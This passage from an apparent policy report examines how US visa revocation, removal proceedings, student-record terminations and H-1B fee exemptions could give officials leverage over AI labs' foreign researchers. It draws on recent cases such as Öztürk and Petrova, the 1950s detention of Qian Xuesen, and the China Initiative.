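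### From a revoked visa to a removal order

Section 1201(i) of the immigration code lets the secretary of state or a consular officer revoke a visa at any time, and it does not list grounds for doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) suggests that Congress could require officials to make certain findings first. State Department guidance bars consular officers from revoking the temporary visa of someone already in the country, except for drunk driving. Those decisions are therefore generally made in Washington, where an official in the Visa Office receives a request and a summary of the available intelligence, according to the American Institute of Physics.

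Officials can also revoke a visa provisionally. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Revocation of visas*, the visa becomes valid again immediately if they reverse that decision. The procedure presumably exists so that officials can act on a suspicion before checking it. An official could also use it to bargain, by offering to restore the visa.

Once a revocation has made someone deportable, DHS decides whether to seek their deportation. If it does, its enforcement arm, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), files a Notice to Appear with an immigration court, listing the alleged facts and the legal charge. The person may bring a lawyer at their own expense. An immigration judge decides whether DHS has proved the charge. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which, like the immigration courts, is part of the Justice Department. A person who loses there can go to a federal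 appeals court.

Permanent residents do not depend on a temporary visa, so the government needs a different charge to deport them. One is the foreign-policy ground, which covers anyone whose presence or activities the secretary of state reasonably believes could seriously harm American foreign policy. If the case rests on lawful beliefs, statements or associations, the secretary must personally determine that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake and report this to Congress. DHS can also rescind a green card in its first five years if the holder was never eligible for it.

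Officials can avoid the restriction on punishing speech when the person is on a temporary visa. The Congressional Research Service observes that revoking the visa and charging the person with having no valid visa may be easier than defending a foreign-policy finding. The immigration judge then checks whether the person has a valid visa, and the reason for the revocation may never come up.

### Who can contest what

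| Decision | Who makes it | Who can contest it, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a visa abroad | A consular officer | The applicant can reapply but normally cannot sue; a US citizen can sue only over their own constitutional rights |
| Revocation of a visa | A consular officer or the secretary of state | The holder, but only in a removal case that rests on the revocation alone |
| Cancellation of a visa at the border | A customs officer | The holder, in federal court, as Kseniia Petrova did |
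| Termination of a student's immigration record | ICE | The student, in federal court but not in immigration court |
| Detention | ICE | The detainee, in federal court, though appeals courts disagree about when |
| Removal | An immigration judge, on charges from DHS | The person, before that judge, then the Board, then a federal appeals court |
| Revocation of an approved green-card petition | DHS | Whoever filed the petition, often the employer, by an appeal within DHS |

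A person whose visa the State Department has revoked can challenge the decision only if DHS tries to deport them on that ground alone. Krunal and Tejal Patel, two Canadians with investor visas, argued that the department had revoked theirs under a policy of checking visa holders against a national crime database. According to LAW.co's *Patel v. Rubio* (2026), a federal court dismissed their case in August 2026 without deciding whether the policy was lawful, because the statute gave it no power to hear the challenge. A researcher in that position could stay and work until DHS acted, but could not travel safely or make anyone explain the decision.

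Visa refusals abroad are even harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that an American woman had no constitutional interest in the admission to the country of her husband, who had been refused a visa in El Salvador with little explanation. An AI company whose new recruit is refused a visa would have trouble making a stronger claim. Courts make an exception when a refusal burdens an American's freedom of speech, but even then the government needs only a reason that is legitimate on its face.

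Employers have a formal right of appeal only in the last row of the table, where the researcher has none. The secretary of homeland security may withdraw approval of a green-card petition for any "good and sufficient cause", and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bouarfa v. Mayorkas* (2024) that courts cannot review such a decision. The National Immigration Forum's *Revocation of Student Visas and Termination of SEVIS Records* cites the case as upholding the power to revoke visas, but the case concerned a green-card petition.

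Courts have been most useful to people in detention, who can ask a federal judge to release them through a habeas corpus petition. The government argues that they must instead raise their objections in the removal case, which can take years. In July 2026 a divided appeals court in Richmond rejected that argument in the case of Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University scholar who had supported Palestinian rights (Raymond, 2026, *Court rejects Trump administration’s bid to re-detain pro-Palestinian Georgetown scholar*). But two other appeals courts had recently overturned rulings that freed the campus activists Mahmoud Khalil and Mohsen Mahdawi, both permanent residents (The Jerusalem Post, *US Court denies Donald Trump admin. request to re-arrest pro-Palestinian student*). Until the Supreme Court settles the question, a detained researcher's chance of quick release depends partly on where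 ICE is holding them when their lawyer files.

Release from detention is still possible. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge ordered ICE to free a Princeton doctoral student it had arrested at Reagan National Airport two weeks earlier, according to *Federal judge orders release of Princeton PhD student from ICE detention* (Rajaee, 2026).

### Rümeysa Öztürk

In March 2025, masked immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student of child development at Tufts University, on a street near Boston. A year earlier she had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university for dismissing student senate resolutions, including one demanding that Tufts acknowledge a genocide in Palestine. The State Department had revoked her visa without telling her, after DHS and ICE assessed that her associations could undermine American foreign policy.

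DHS charged her only with having a revoked visa. A letter from the same day mentioned the foreign-policy ground only as a possible basis for terminating her student record. Foreign policy was therefore the government's reason for choosing her, but not the legal ground on which it tried to remove her.

A federal judge in Vermont released her on bail on 9 May, after six weeks in detention. On 29 January 2026 the immigration court ended the removal case because DHS had not proved that she was deportable, according to ACLU's *28j Letter* (2026), which her lawyers sent to a federal appeals court. In the letter, her lawyers also argued against the government's position that a detainee must save her constitutional objections to detention for the appeal against a removal order. Under that rule, someone who wins in immigration court may never be able to raise them, however long she was detained.

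The government appealed. In April it also fired Roopal Patel, the immigration judge who had ruled for Öztürk, according to WBUR's *Trump administration fires Boston immigration judge who issued ruling in Öztürk case* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Patel was one of dozens of immigration judges dismissed, so her ruling may not have been the reason, but her colleagues would almost certainly have seen that it could have been.

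Öztürk and the government settled the same month. According to the ACLU of Vermont, whose lawyers helped represent her, the government acknowledged that she had been in the country lawfully throughout, and both sides asked the Board to close the removal case. She had finished her doctorate in February and has gone home to Türkiye, as she says she always planned.

She won on nearly every point, but it took more than a year, even with several legal organisations behind her and a university that supported her in court. An official who wanted to deter other foreign students from signing articles could still regard the case as a success, because those students had seen her arrested. The settlement also ended her detention case before the appeals court ruled, so it left no precedent for others in her position.

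### AAUP v. Rubio

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association brought the broadest challenge. They sued in March 2025, arguing that the administration had a policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian views. Suing over a policy avoided the limits on contesting a single revocation, and it spared people who were afraid to sue in their own names from having to do so.

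Judge William Young heard 15 witnesses over nine days in July 2025 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Knight Institute Files Notice of Cross-Appeal*). On 30 September he ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by revoking visas and deporting people for the views they expressed (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *AAUP v. Rubio*). In January 2026 he ordered the government to stop arresting, detaining and deporting the two associations' foreign members over their pro-Palestinian advocacy. In that order, he found that the secretaries of state and homeland security had acted "intentionally and in concert" to chill protected speech (AAUP, *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*).

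Both sides appealed to the First Circuit, where the plaintiffs filed their brief in August 2026. They want the whole policy blocked permanently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*. Kaya (2026) reports in *Trump yönetimine Filistin tokadı! Yargıç vize iptallerini anayasaya aykırı buldu* that the same month, in a case brought by Stanford's student newspaper, Judge Noelle Wise also found that revoking students' visas over pro-Palestinian views violates free speech.

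Young's order does little directly for researchers at frontier labs, because few of them belong to either association and the order concerns one political subject. But if the government may not deport people for their views on Gaza, it presumably may not deport them for their views on AI regulation either. To use this argument, a researcher would have to show that the government acted because of their views. The plaintiffs in Boston had a group of similar cases and testimony about them from officials, which a single engineer with a cancelled visa would not have.

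### Kseniia Petrova

In February 2025, Kseniia Petrova, a Russian biologist at Harvard Medical School, flew back to Boston from France with frog embryo samples for her laboratory and did not declare them. A customs officer questioned her and cancelled her visa, though officials had not objected to anything she had published. She feared prison in Russia, where she had opposed the war on Ukraine. Officials held her briefly in Vermont and then sent her to an immigration jail in Louisiana.

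Prosecutors later charged her with smuggling, then added counts of concealing facts and making false statements. Her lawyers said the government brought criminal charges only once it seemed likely to lose the immigration case. She was released on bail in June 2025, after four months in detention, but could not return to her laboratory until a court allowed it in January 2026.

In April 2026 Judge Christina Reiss ruled that the officer had no authority to cancel Petrova's visa over the samples, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Officer improperly canceled visa of Harvard scholar charged with frog embryo smuggling* (2026). The State Department can revoke a visa for almost any reason, but customs officers have only limited powers to cancel one. The bar on judicial review in section 1201(i) applies to revocations under that section, which may be why Petrova could obtain a ruling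 that the Patels could not. DHS still maintained that Petrova had lied to officers and that they had detained her lawfully.

Petrova told Meduza (2026), a Russian news site based in exile, that prosecutors had offered, about a year before the case ended, to drop it if she accepted deportation. Friends advised her to take the offer, but she refused because her laboratory and her life were in Boston. An American charged with the same offence could have pleaded guilty, paid a fine and gone back to work, but in Petrova's case the government could also bargain with her immigration status.

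On 4 November 2026 a judge dismissed all the charges at the prosecutors' request. The prosecutors said that the cost of continuing outweighed the public interest and called the claim of a vindictive prosecution "meritless" (Associated Press, *Scientist who brought frog embryos to Boston for cancer research is cleared*, 2026). Petrova says the court had recently found the timing of the charges suspicious and ordered prosecutors to hand over documents about how the case began. She thinks they may have chosen to drop the case rather than comply. She is now seeking asylum.

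Her lawyers also argued that the administration was prosecuting her as a way to attack her employer, Harvard, with which it was in a bitter dispute in the spring of 2025. This remains an allegation, because the case ended before any documents that might support it became public. Of these cases, hers is still the closest parallel to the danger Anthropic described in its prospectus, that officials might punish an institution through its foreign staff.

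### Student records

ICE can also put a foreign student's status in doubt without a visa revocation, by terminating the student's record in SEVIS, its database of foreign students. Recent graduates working at AI companies under Optional Practical Training face the same risk, because their permission to work depends on an active record.

In the spring of 2025, ICE terminated thousands of international students' status records, often without telling the student or the university why. Students filed dozens of lawsuits challenging the loss of their student status rather than the visa revocations, which the courts could not have reviewed. Judges were receptive, and in late April the administration restored the records but stressed that it had not reversed any visa revocation.

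New guidance then gave ICE a firmer basis for doing the same thing. According to the memo quoted by AIP, once the State Department confirms that it has revoked a student's visa with immediate effect, ICE may terminate the student's record on that ground and should take steps towards removal. ICE can also supply the derogatory information on which the State Department relies, so a suspicion at ICE can lead to a revoked visa, which then gives ICE grounds to act.

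ICE probably reversed course so quickly in April 2025 in large part because it had terminated so many students' records. It would have met much less resistance if it had terminated only ten. Instead, thousands of students at hundreds of universities lost their records within weeks, and judges across the country repeatedly saw the same unexplained decision.

### The official totals

According to EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026), the State Department announced on 12 January 2026 that it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since Donald Trump returned to office, and it raised that total to more than 175,000 on 10 August and more than 300,000 on 20 October. The average was roughly 2,500 revocations a week between the January and August announcements and 12,500 a week between the August and October ones.

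The jump may have little to do with skilled workers. In August officials were preparing to cancel up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had applied for asylum (Associated Press, *U.S. set for largest mass visa revocation in history*, 2026). If they carried out much of that plan by October, those cancellations would account for most of the increase. Experts quoted in WYSU's *Trump administration plans to revoke up to 200,000 visas, official says* (2026) considered the plan largely performative. An asylum applicant can generally stay while the claim is pending, even if the visa is revoked.

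The department attributed most of the first 175,000 revocations to "criminal activity", and named assault, drunk driving, theft and drug offences as the leading causes. But the category covers "law enforcement encounters", which can include an arrest that never led to a conviction. Greene (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* that the department gave examples without evidence or names. Other stated reasons were fraud, breaking the terms of a visa, calls for violence and threats to national security. The department also said it had revoked the visas of several people who "celebrated" the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, including one who had written that Kirk "died too late".

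Since August 2025 the State Department has said that it continuously vets all 55 million visa holders, including their social media accounts, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations*. Even 300,000 revocations would be only about half a percent of that number, and the risk for a researcher with no police record is lower than average. The totals are a poor measure of political pressure, because people across the labs would hear about it if three well-known researchers lost their visas, even though the totals would barely change.

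In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio singled out those in "critical fields" and those with Communist Party connections. By December 2025 more than 8,000 foreign students of all nationalities had reportedly lost a visa or their student status, according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure does not show how many were Chinese or studied computing.

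### Kai Chen and the green-card stage

Kai Chen is the best-known frontier-lab researcher to have lost an immigration case since 2025. Chen, a Canadian who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had lived in the United States for 12 years when the government refused her a green card in April 2025. According to *Top OpenAI Researcher Denied Green Card, Raising AI Talent Concerns*, she left for Canada and planned to work remotely until the matter was resolved. Her colleague Noam Brown wrote that he was "deeply concerned", and many people saw the refusal as part of the wider crackdown.

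Officials probably refused Chen a green card for administrative reasons. She had applied before she joined OpenAI, and the company said there might have been a problem with the paperwork. WLS-AM reported her saying that it "really sucks" to be refused after waiting so long, but that she felt lucky overall. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials refused her because of her work, her opinions or her employer. At the time of the 2025 coverage, she was in Canada, still working for OpenAI, and her green card was unresolved.

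Even so, her case shows the limits of an employer's protection. OpenAI kept her in her job, which many firms would not have done, and as a Canadian she could wait comfortably in Canada, but the company could not approve her application. An Iranian or Russian colleague might have had no safe country to wait in, and one from China might have had to work under another government's scrutiny.

An applicant for a green card can finish the process inside the United States (adjustment of status) or collect an immigrant visa at a consulate abroad. Someone who applies from inside can usually remain while the case is pending and, if refused, can often renew the application before an immigration judge. If a consulate refuses someone who applies abroad, courts do not normally review the decision. Moving applicants from the first route to the second would therefore give officials more power over them without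 changing who qualifies.

In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to nationals of 75 countries, saying that too many immigrants from those countries relied on welfare. Plaintiffs challenging the policy argue that the law requires an individual decision and that a cable told officers to refuse applicants on nationality alone. The government replies that it has only paused the visas and that officers still consider each case. The pause applies even to highly paid engineers, who are very unlikely to claim welfare.

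### Entry, renewal and work on content moderation

Researchers who already have a job and valid status face consular review again if they travel abroad after their visa expires. In December 2025 the State Department began requiring H-1B applicants and their families to make their social media profiles public. An internal cable that month, which news agencies obtained, told consular officers to check applicants' CVs and LinkedIn pages for work in content moderation, fact-checking, online safety and similar fields. It told officers to seek a finding of ineligibility against anyone who had taken part in censoring protected speech in the United States. The instruction covered visa renewals as well as first-time applications.

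The cable's obvious targets were staff at social media companies, but AI companies employ people with similar titles. Some decide which requests a model should refuse, and others build filters to enforce those decisions. Blocking instructions for a cyberattack is hardly censorship, but an officer who disliked a model's answers on politics might consider its safety team censors. On a hostile reading of the cable, an engineer who worked on the stricter filter for Fable 5 could have to defend that work at her next visa interview.

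A consular officer can delay a visa without making a final decision. When a case needs more checks, the officer marks it "refused" and places it in administrative processing, which has no fixed length. Most courts let applicants sue over an unreasonable delay because they do not regard this kind of refusal as final, but some courts disagree. A successful suit only compels the consulate to decide, and it can still refuse the visa.

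### The H-1B fee and the power to exempt

Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee by proclamation, using a statute that lets the president restrict the entry of any class of foreigners he considers detrimental to the country. The fee applied mainly to petitions for workers who were abroad. Students already in the United States could normally switch to an H-1B without it, so it did not affect many of the graduates AI labs hire.

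The proclamation also let the secretary of homeland security exempt a single worker, everyone at a company or a whole industry from the fee, if hiring them was in the national interest and did not threaten security or welfare. Later guidance called exemptions extraordinarily rare. Employers had to show, among other things, that no American was available for the job and that charging the fee would significantly harm American interests.

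Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, six months before the Massachusetts ruling against it. The exemption has little value while court orders block collection of the fee, but it would matter again if the government won its appeal.

The power to grant exemptions gives officials leverage that is hard to challenge. They impose a burden on everybody, so no company can complain that it was singled out, and then lift it for some. A company that wants an exemption has a reason to avoid quarrels with the department that grants it, even if nobody there has mentioned a quarrel. A company that is refused has only been denied a favour, and it will struggle to prove retaliation when almost everyone else was refused too.

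The fee would give the government more leverage over a small start-up or a university laboratory than over a rich frontier lab. That leverage is much stronger when people cannot pay to get around a rule and need an exemption. In June 2025 Trump barred most nationals of 12 countries, including Iran and Haiti, but made an exception for athletes and team staff coming to the 2026 World Cup. Iranian computer scientists had no comparable exception. Even the World Cup exception did not guarantee entry, since officials reportedly turned away some support staff and match officials who seemed to qualify.

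Exemptions give officials leverage when they can decide case by case, without published criteria or an appeal, as Lutnick did in exempting Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026. Exemptions are still often humane, and a rule without any would be harsher.

### Pressing a lab through its researchers

There seems to be no documented case in which American officials revoked a visa, refused a green card or began a deportation to pressure an AI lab. Chen's case does not qualify. Anthropic's prospectus describes only a risk, and the June 2026 order affected foreign staff through export law rather than immigration law.

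The government has also used immigration rules against the labs themselves. OpenAI paid $3.2 million to settle a Justice Department case about how it and Statsig, another technology company, recruited for jobs connected with green-card applications, according to AskFuzz's *OpenAI pays $3.2M to settle US visa discrimination case*. Before applying, employers must show that they cannot find a qualified American. The department alleged that the companies had made these jobs harder for Americans to find, for instance by leaving them off their public careers pages. OpenAI disagreed. The settlement is small for OpenAI, but a company under scrutiny may file fewer green-card applications or file them more slowly, and its foreign staff would then wait longer.

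Outside AI, the administration has openly used visas to put pressure on a third party. In January 2025 Rubio stopped the American embassy in Bogotá from issuing visas because Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, had refused to accept two deportation flights. The embassy resumed after Petro gave way. The Colombians waiting for visas had done nothing wrong and had no influence over the dispute. Rubio relied on a law about countries that refuse to take back their own citizens. No equivalent law exists for companies, but an official could act against a lab's researchers without one, because section 1201(i) allows him to revoke their visas one at a time without giving a reason.

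It would be difficult to prove that he had done so to punish the lab. According to the ACLU of Vermont, internal documents released through the AAUP lawsuit showed that officials had found no ground for acting against Öztürk except the article. The documents became public in January 2026, ten months after her arrest, and only because two associations had taken the government to trial. A researcher who lost a visa while abroad, and whose employer preferred to move her quietly to its London office, would probably never see the equivalent documents in her own case.

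## Qian Xuesen, 1950 to 1955

A government that deports a researcher usually loses control over what that person does next. In the early 1950s, American officials tried to avoid this with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). They revoked his security clearance, ordered him deported, and then forbade him to leave because of what he knew. He left in 1955 and a year later was running China's missile research.

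Qian, whose name older documents spell Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States as a student in 1935. He earned his doctorate at Caltech and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war he worked on secret rocket projects, and in 1945 the Army sent him to Germany with the temporary rank of colonel to question German rocket scientists. He became a permanent resident in 1947, according to the State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955). He held a security clearance while still a Chinese citizen, which today's rules would almost certainly prevent.

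### The lost clearance and the seized luggage

On 6 June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian's security clearance. Caltech Library's *Death of JPL co founder* attributes the withdrawal to Communist associations. He kept his professorship but could no longer take part in the secret work that made up much of American rocketry.

That summer Qian prepared to go to China. In Goodstein's interview *Lee Alvin DuBridge (Part II)* (1982), Lee DuBridge, Caltech's president, remembered him asking for a few months' leave to see his elderly parents. But two weeks after losing his clearance, Qian had also announced that he would resign, which seems inconsistent with planning only a family visit. Perhaps he had not made up his mind.

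DuBridge thought the trouble began with a passing remark. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, heard about the trip and said that Qian should not be allowed to go. In DuBridge's account, somebody took this seriously and used the charge of Communism as a way to stop him. This account cannot be complete, because the Army had acted on the same suspicion two months earlier. But it would explain why officials used a deportation law against a man they wanted to keep in the country.

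*Telegram 354 from Geneva* (1955), in which the American negotiator Johnson recorded the account of his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan, gives the most precise dates. Officials seized Qian's luggage in August 1950, alleging that it contained classified material, and on 23 August they told him not to leave. The Immigration Service arrested him on 7 September and held him until he posted bail of $15,000 on 23 September. Wang was arguing his government's case, but American accounts agree with him in outline. Officials who examined the papers found nothing classified, but Johnson told Wang in 1955 that it was still a "question of fact" whether Qian had tried to take secret documents.

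DuBridge visited Qian in detention near the port of Los Angeles. The room was comfortable enough, but DuBridge thought the arrest was a terrible blow to Qian's self-respect and eventually made him very bitter.

### The evidence that he was a Communist

To justify deporting Qian, the government alleged that he had belonged to the Communist Party before the war and had concealed this when he returned from a visit to China in 1947. DuBridge recalled that the evidence at the hearings was a typed list of people at a meeting of a Communist group at Caltech, with "Tsien" written at the side.

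The group existed. Some members later admitted belonging to it, and a court sent its organiser, the chemist Sidney Weinbaum, to prison for perjury. DuBridge saw a copy of the list and had no reason to think it was forged. Qian acknowledged going to several of the gatherings.

But he said he had gone as a lonely newcomer after friendly people invited him to their homes, had signed nothing, and could not remember anyone using the word "communist". The last part is a little hard to believe. Still, a name in the margin of a list shows at most that he attended, and he may never have thought of himself as joining anything.

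Qian's colleagues vouched for him, and Kimball later said that Qian "was no more a Communist than I was" (quoted in Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*). Their statements are good evidence about Qian in 1950 but much weaker evidence about his activities in the 1930s. DuBridge, for example, did not come to Caltech as president until 1946. Qian's later rise in the Chinese Communist Party doesn't settle whether he was a Communist earlier, since it came after the Americans had detained him. *Early Cold War*, an online exhibition, concludes that his allegiance at the time "remains a mystery", which seems fair.

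None of this evidence concerned spying. Past membership was enough to make a foreigner deportable, however harmless he had been since.

### Ordered out and forbidden to leave

In April 1951 the Immigration Service declared Qian subject to deportation but did not deport him. Two months later the government issued regulations, under a 1918 wartime law, that let it stop certain foreigners from leaving. Congress renewed the power in the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952, as the United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference (1954) explained in a press statement. Foreigners did not ordinarily need permission to leave, so officials had to issue a restraining order against each person they wanted to keep, according to *Despatch 2 from Geneva* (Johnson, 1955).

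Qian was therefore under two contradictory orders. The head of the Immigration Service in Los Angeles acknowledged this in March 1953, according to a New York Times report that Wang quoted at Geneva.

The government benefited from trying to deport Qian while barring him from leaving. Withdrawing his clearance cut him off from new secrets, and the restraining order stopped him from taking those he already knew to China. The deportation case also let officials control his daily life, because they released him on parole and forbade him to leave Los Angeles County without permission. Most of the other Chinese whom the government kept from leaving the country only had to report their address and occupation every three months. In 1954 the American delegation claimed that the whole group had "complete freedom of movement", which was untrue of Qian.

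Like Qian, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance over Communist associations. This happened in 1954, and DuBridge thought that it broke him. But Oppenheimer was an American citizen, so no official could threaten to deport him, and he went on running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Frank Marble, Qian's closest colleague, thought Qian was supposed to lose contact with classified work during the delay. In Cohen's *Frank and Ora Lee Marble Oral History Interview* (1997), he recalled that the deportation order specified five years, though he knew others remembered it as open-ended.

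The delay only partly succeeded in making Qian less useful to China. By 1955 his knowledge of particular American weapons was five years old. But he had spent those years writing two books, supervising doctoral students and publishing research, some of which, Marble said, bordered on classified subjects. A 1952 paper dealt with the automatic navigation of long-range rockets. His textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) covered automatic control, which any designer of guided missiles needs. He could also still train engineers and organise research, and China was short of people who could do either.

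### What Caltech could do for him

Caltech found Qian a lawyer and kept him on salary with an office and students, and DuBridge went to Washington to argue for him. Marble believed that the trustees wanted to dismiss Qian and that DuBridge stood up to them. DuBridge remembered no vigorous objections from the trustees, though he supposed that some of them believed the charges.

DuBridge, Caltech's president, was very well connected, and from 1952 he chaired the committee that advised the White House on science. His connections made little difference because Caltech had no say in the decisions about Qian. The Army had withdrawn Qian's clearance, the Immigration Service had brought the deportation case, and the Defense Department judged who knew too much to be allowed to leave. An employer's good reference could not disprove that Qian had attended a meeting years before, and praise for his brilliance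 strengthened the case for keeping him away from China.

Caltech also had to help enforce the restrictions. Clark Millikan, a senior colleague who had visited Qian in detention, supervised his parole and had to swear to report him if he left the county.

Security clearances also gave officials leverage over Qian's American friends. A Navy security officer told Marble that he could keep his own clearance provided he saw Qian only on necessary business. Other colleagues with clearances kept their distance, but Marble and his wife Ora Lee ignored the warning. They found the Qians a house after the family's landlady asked them to leave, drove them into the mountains in breach of the parole, and took them in for their last weeks in the country.

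### The talks in Geneva

By 1954 the Chinese scientists and students the United States was holding had become a diplomatic problem. China had imprisoned about 40 Americans, according to *Negotiating the Return of Civilians* (Xia, 2021). In May a Chinese spokesman told a reporter that these Americans were hostages for the students, according to a State Department telegram (1954). In another telegram that month, the State Department (1954) asked that its British intermediary make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" of letting the Chinese go.

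The Justice and Defense departments wanted to go further and release Chinese only in direct exchange for Americans. Officials had first held these people because of what they knew. Drumright, in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, called such a barter "dubious morally and legally". He also wrote that very few of the detainees, if any, were good enough scientists to endanger American security by working in China.

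*The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (1954), a State Department telegram, reported that by June 1954 Qian was the only person the Defense Department had found it could not let go. It also reported that he "no longer wishes to leave". Yet in June 1955 Qian wrote to Chen Shutong, a senior Chinese official, that he was anxious to return and needed help. He may have changed his mind, or he may have told the Americans in 1954 what seemed safe. The family believed that their telephone was tapped, and he had good reason to hide a wish to go and work for a Communist government.

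According to the State Department's *Introduction* to the records of the US-China ambassadorial talks, China freed 11 captured American airmen on 31 July 1955, the day before the talks opened. On 2 August the American ambassador, Johnson, assured his Chinese counterpart, Wang, that the United States was not preventing any Chinese from leaving. This was not yet true, because the Immigration Service did not revoke Qian's restraining order, the last in force, until 3 August.

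On 7 August the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) reproached Wang for not rebutting Johnson's assurances and reminded him of Qian's letter. Wang presented the case on 8 August, so his speech can't have caused a release that officials had approved five days earlier.

The story that the United States swapped Qian for the airmen is harder to dismiss. The dates fit, Qian's wife was convinced of it, and Marble tended to believe it, though he could not document it. But the Chinese documents that Xia translated show Beijing trying to avoid an exchange of convicted Americans for students. It freed the airmen to deprive Washington of a pretext and help bring about higher-level talks, above all about Taiwan. The United States had already lifted the other restraining orders that spring. Keeping one last scientist would have undermined Johnson's demand that China let Americans go, and that may have been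 reason enough to release him.

Qian sailed from Los Angeles on 17 September. The ambassador had waited for confirmation that Qian had left before using the news in the talks (Johnson, 1955, *Telegram 732 from Geneva*). Qian took no technical papers with him, and Marble kept enough of his manuscripts and notes to fill two filing cabinets.

### What China gained

In 1956 the Chinese government made Qian the first director of the Fifth Academy, its new missile research institute. He led the development of the Dongfeng ballistic missiles and played a large part in the space programme that grew out of them. Kimball called the American treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

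China would very probably have built missiles without Qian. The Soviet Union supplied rockets to copy and engineers to explain them until the two countries split around 1960, and other Chinese engineers with Western training held senior posts. Fewer people had, like Qian, seen a large military rocket programme from the inside, and he also had the standing to persuade China's leaders to pay for one. His absence might have delayed China's missiles by several years, but there is no agreed estimate.

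Much of the writing about Qian is also meant to make a point. Official Chinese biographies celebrate him as a national hero and give no references. American accounts often use him as a warning. In *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, his old teacher Theodore von Kármán introduces the story as a lesson about "science and politics and simple human justice".

Kimball said that "we forced him to go", while Caltech Library writes that Qian decided to return. Both are partly right, because the deportation order stood throughout but by 1955 he wanted to leave. By then the government had to either release an embittered expert or hold him indefinitely without a criminal charge. Its chance to have him stay willingly had been in 1950, when he had a chair at Caltech and, by his colleagues' account, was happy there.

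The deportation order still affected Qian around 1980. When Caltech offered him its alumni award, he wrote to Marble that he couldn't collect it in person because he expected the Americans to turn him away as a deportee.

### The scientists who stayed

Qian's case is weak evidence of what usually happens when a government lets foreign scientists leave. Between 1951 and May 1954, 434 Chinese students applied to leave the United States, and officials refused 120 of them. The Defense Department's review then found only one real missile expert among those the country was still holding.

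The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, which studied student exchanges, put the number of detained Chinese at about 150 and found that only 39 went back once they were free to. Officials had delayed them long enough for many to find permanent jobs and settle. If the aim was to keep trained people out of China, the restraining orders were fairly successful, which a history focused on Qian, who did return, would miss.

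Most of the people affected had no secrets. In 1954, 26 of them petitioned President Eisenhower, saying they had never had access to classified information and that some had left wives and children in China. They had received no answer when The Harvard Crimson reported on the petition in *The Paper Curtain* (1954).

Immigration status could also keep people in the country without a restraining order. Wang complained in Geneva that the Immigration Service was telling former students to leave by a fixed date or face deportation proceedings, and that they could avoid both by applying for permanent residence. Johnson replied that nobody had to apply, but even on his account, a student who had finished a degree and did not want to return to China had good reason to apply.

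Pressure on those who wanted to leave continued after the orders were lifted. In January 1957 Lin Lanying, a researcher at the electronics company Sylvania, sailed for China. In *Telegram From Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson to the Department of State*, Johnson (1957) reported Wang's allegation that the FBI and immigration officers had pressed her to stay, searched her, and taken her notebooks and $6,800 in travellers' cheques.

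## The China Initiative and how scientists responded

The records of the 1950s show who left the United States and who stayed, but very little about how those who stayed changed their work. The China Initiative provides better evidence of such changes. This Justice Department programme ran from 2018 to 2022 and brought many scientists with ties to China under suspicion. Social scientists have compared the careers of tens of thousands of researchers before and after it began.

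Many of the people affected by the China Initiative were tenured professors with American citizenship, who had no visa to revoke and could not simply be deported. Prosecutors could still threaten them with prison, and funding agencies could withhold their grants.

### Aims and cases

Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, launched the China Initiative in the autumn of 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, including at universities. The government had real cases to cite. Olsen's speech ending the programme, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), listed four recent espionage prosecutions involving China, as well as thefts ranging from semiconductor technology to seeds. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, similarly argues that Chinese espionage combines hacking, theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

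Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, report that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Most of the academics came under suspicion over "research integrity", typically for failing to mention a Chinese post or grant when applying for American money. Funding agencies have good reason to care about such omissions, though they are very different from passing secrets to a foreign government. Lauer (2021), in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes*, writes that undisclosed foreign jobs and grants had led his agency to make ill-informed decisions, and sometimes to fund duplicate projects.

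Several of these prosecutions collapsed. In September 2021 a federal judge threw out charges that a University of Tennessee professor had hidden Chinese ties from NASA, as Courthouse News reports. Earlier that summer, the Justice Department had dropped similar charges against Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher. In January 2022 prosecutors agreed to dismiss 58 of the 59 counts against Simon Ang, a former engineering professor at the University of Arkansas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang pleaded guilty to the remaining count, making a false statement to the FBI.

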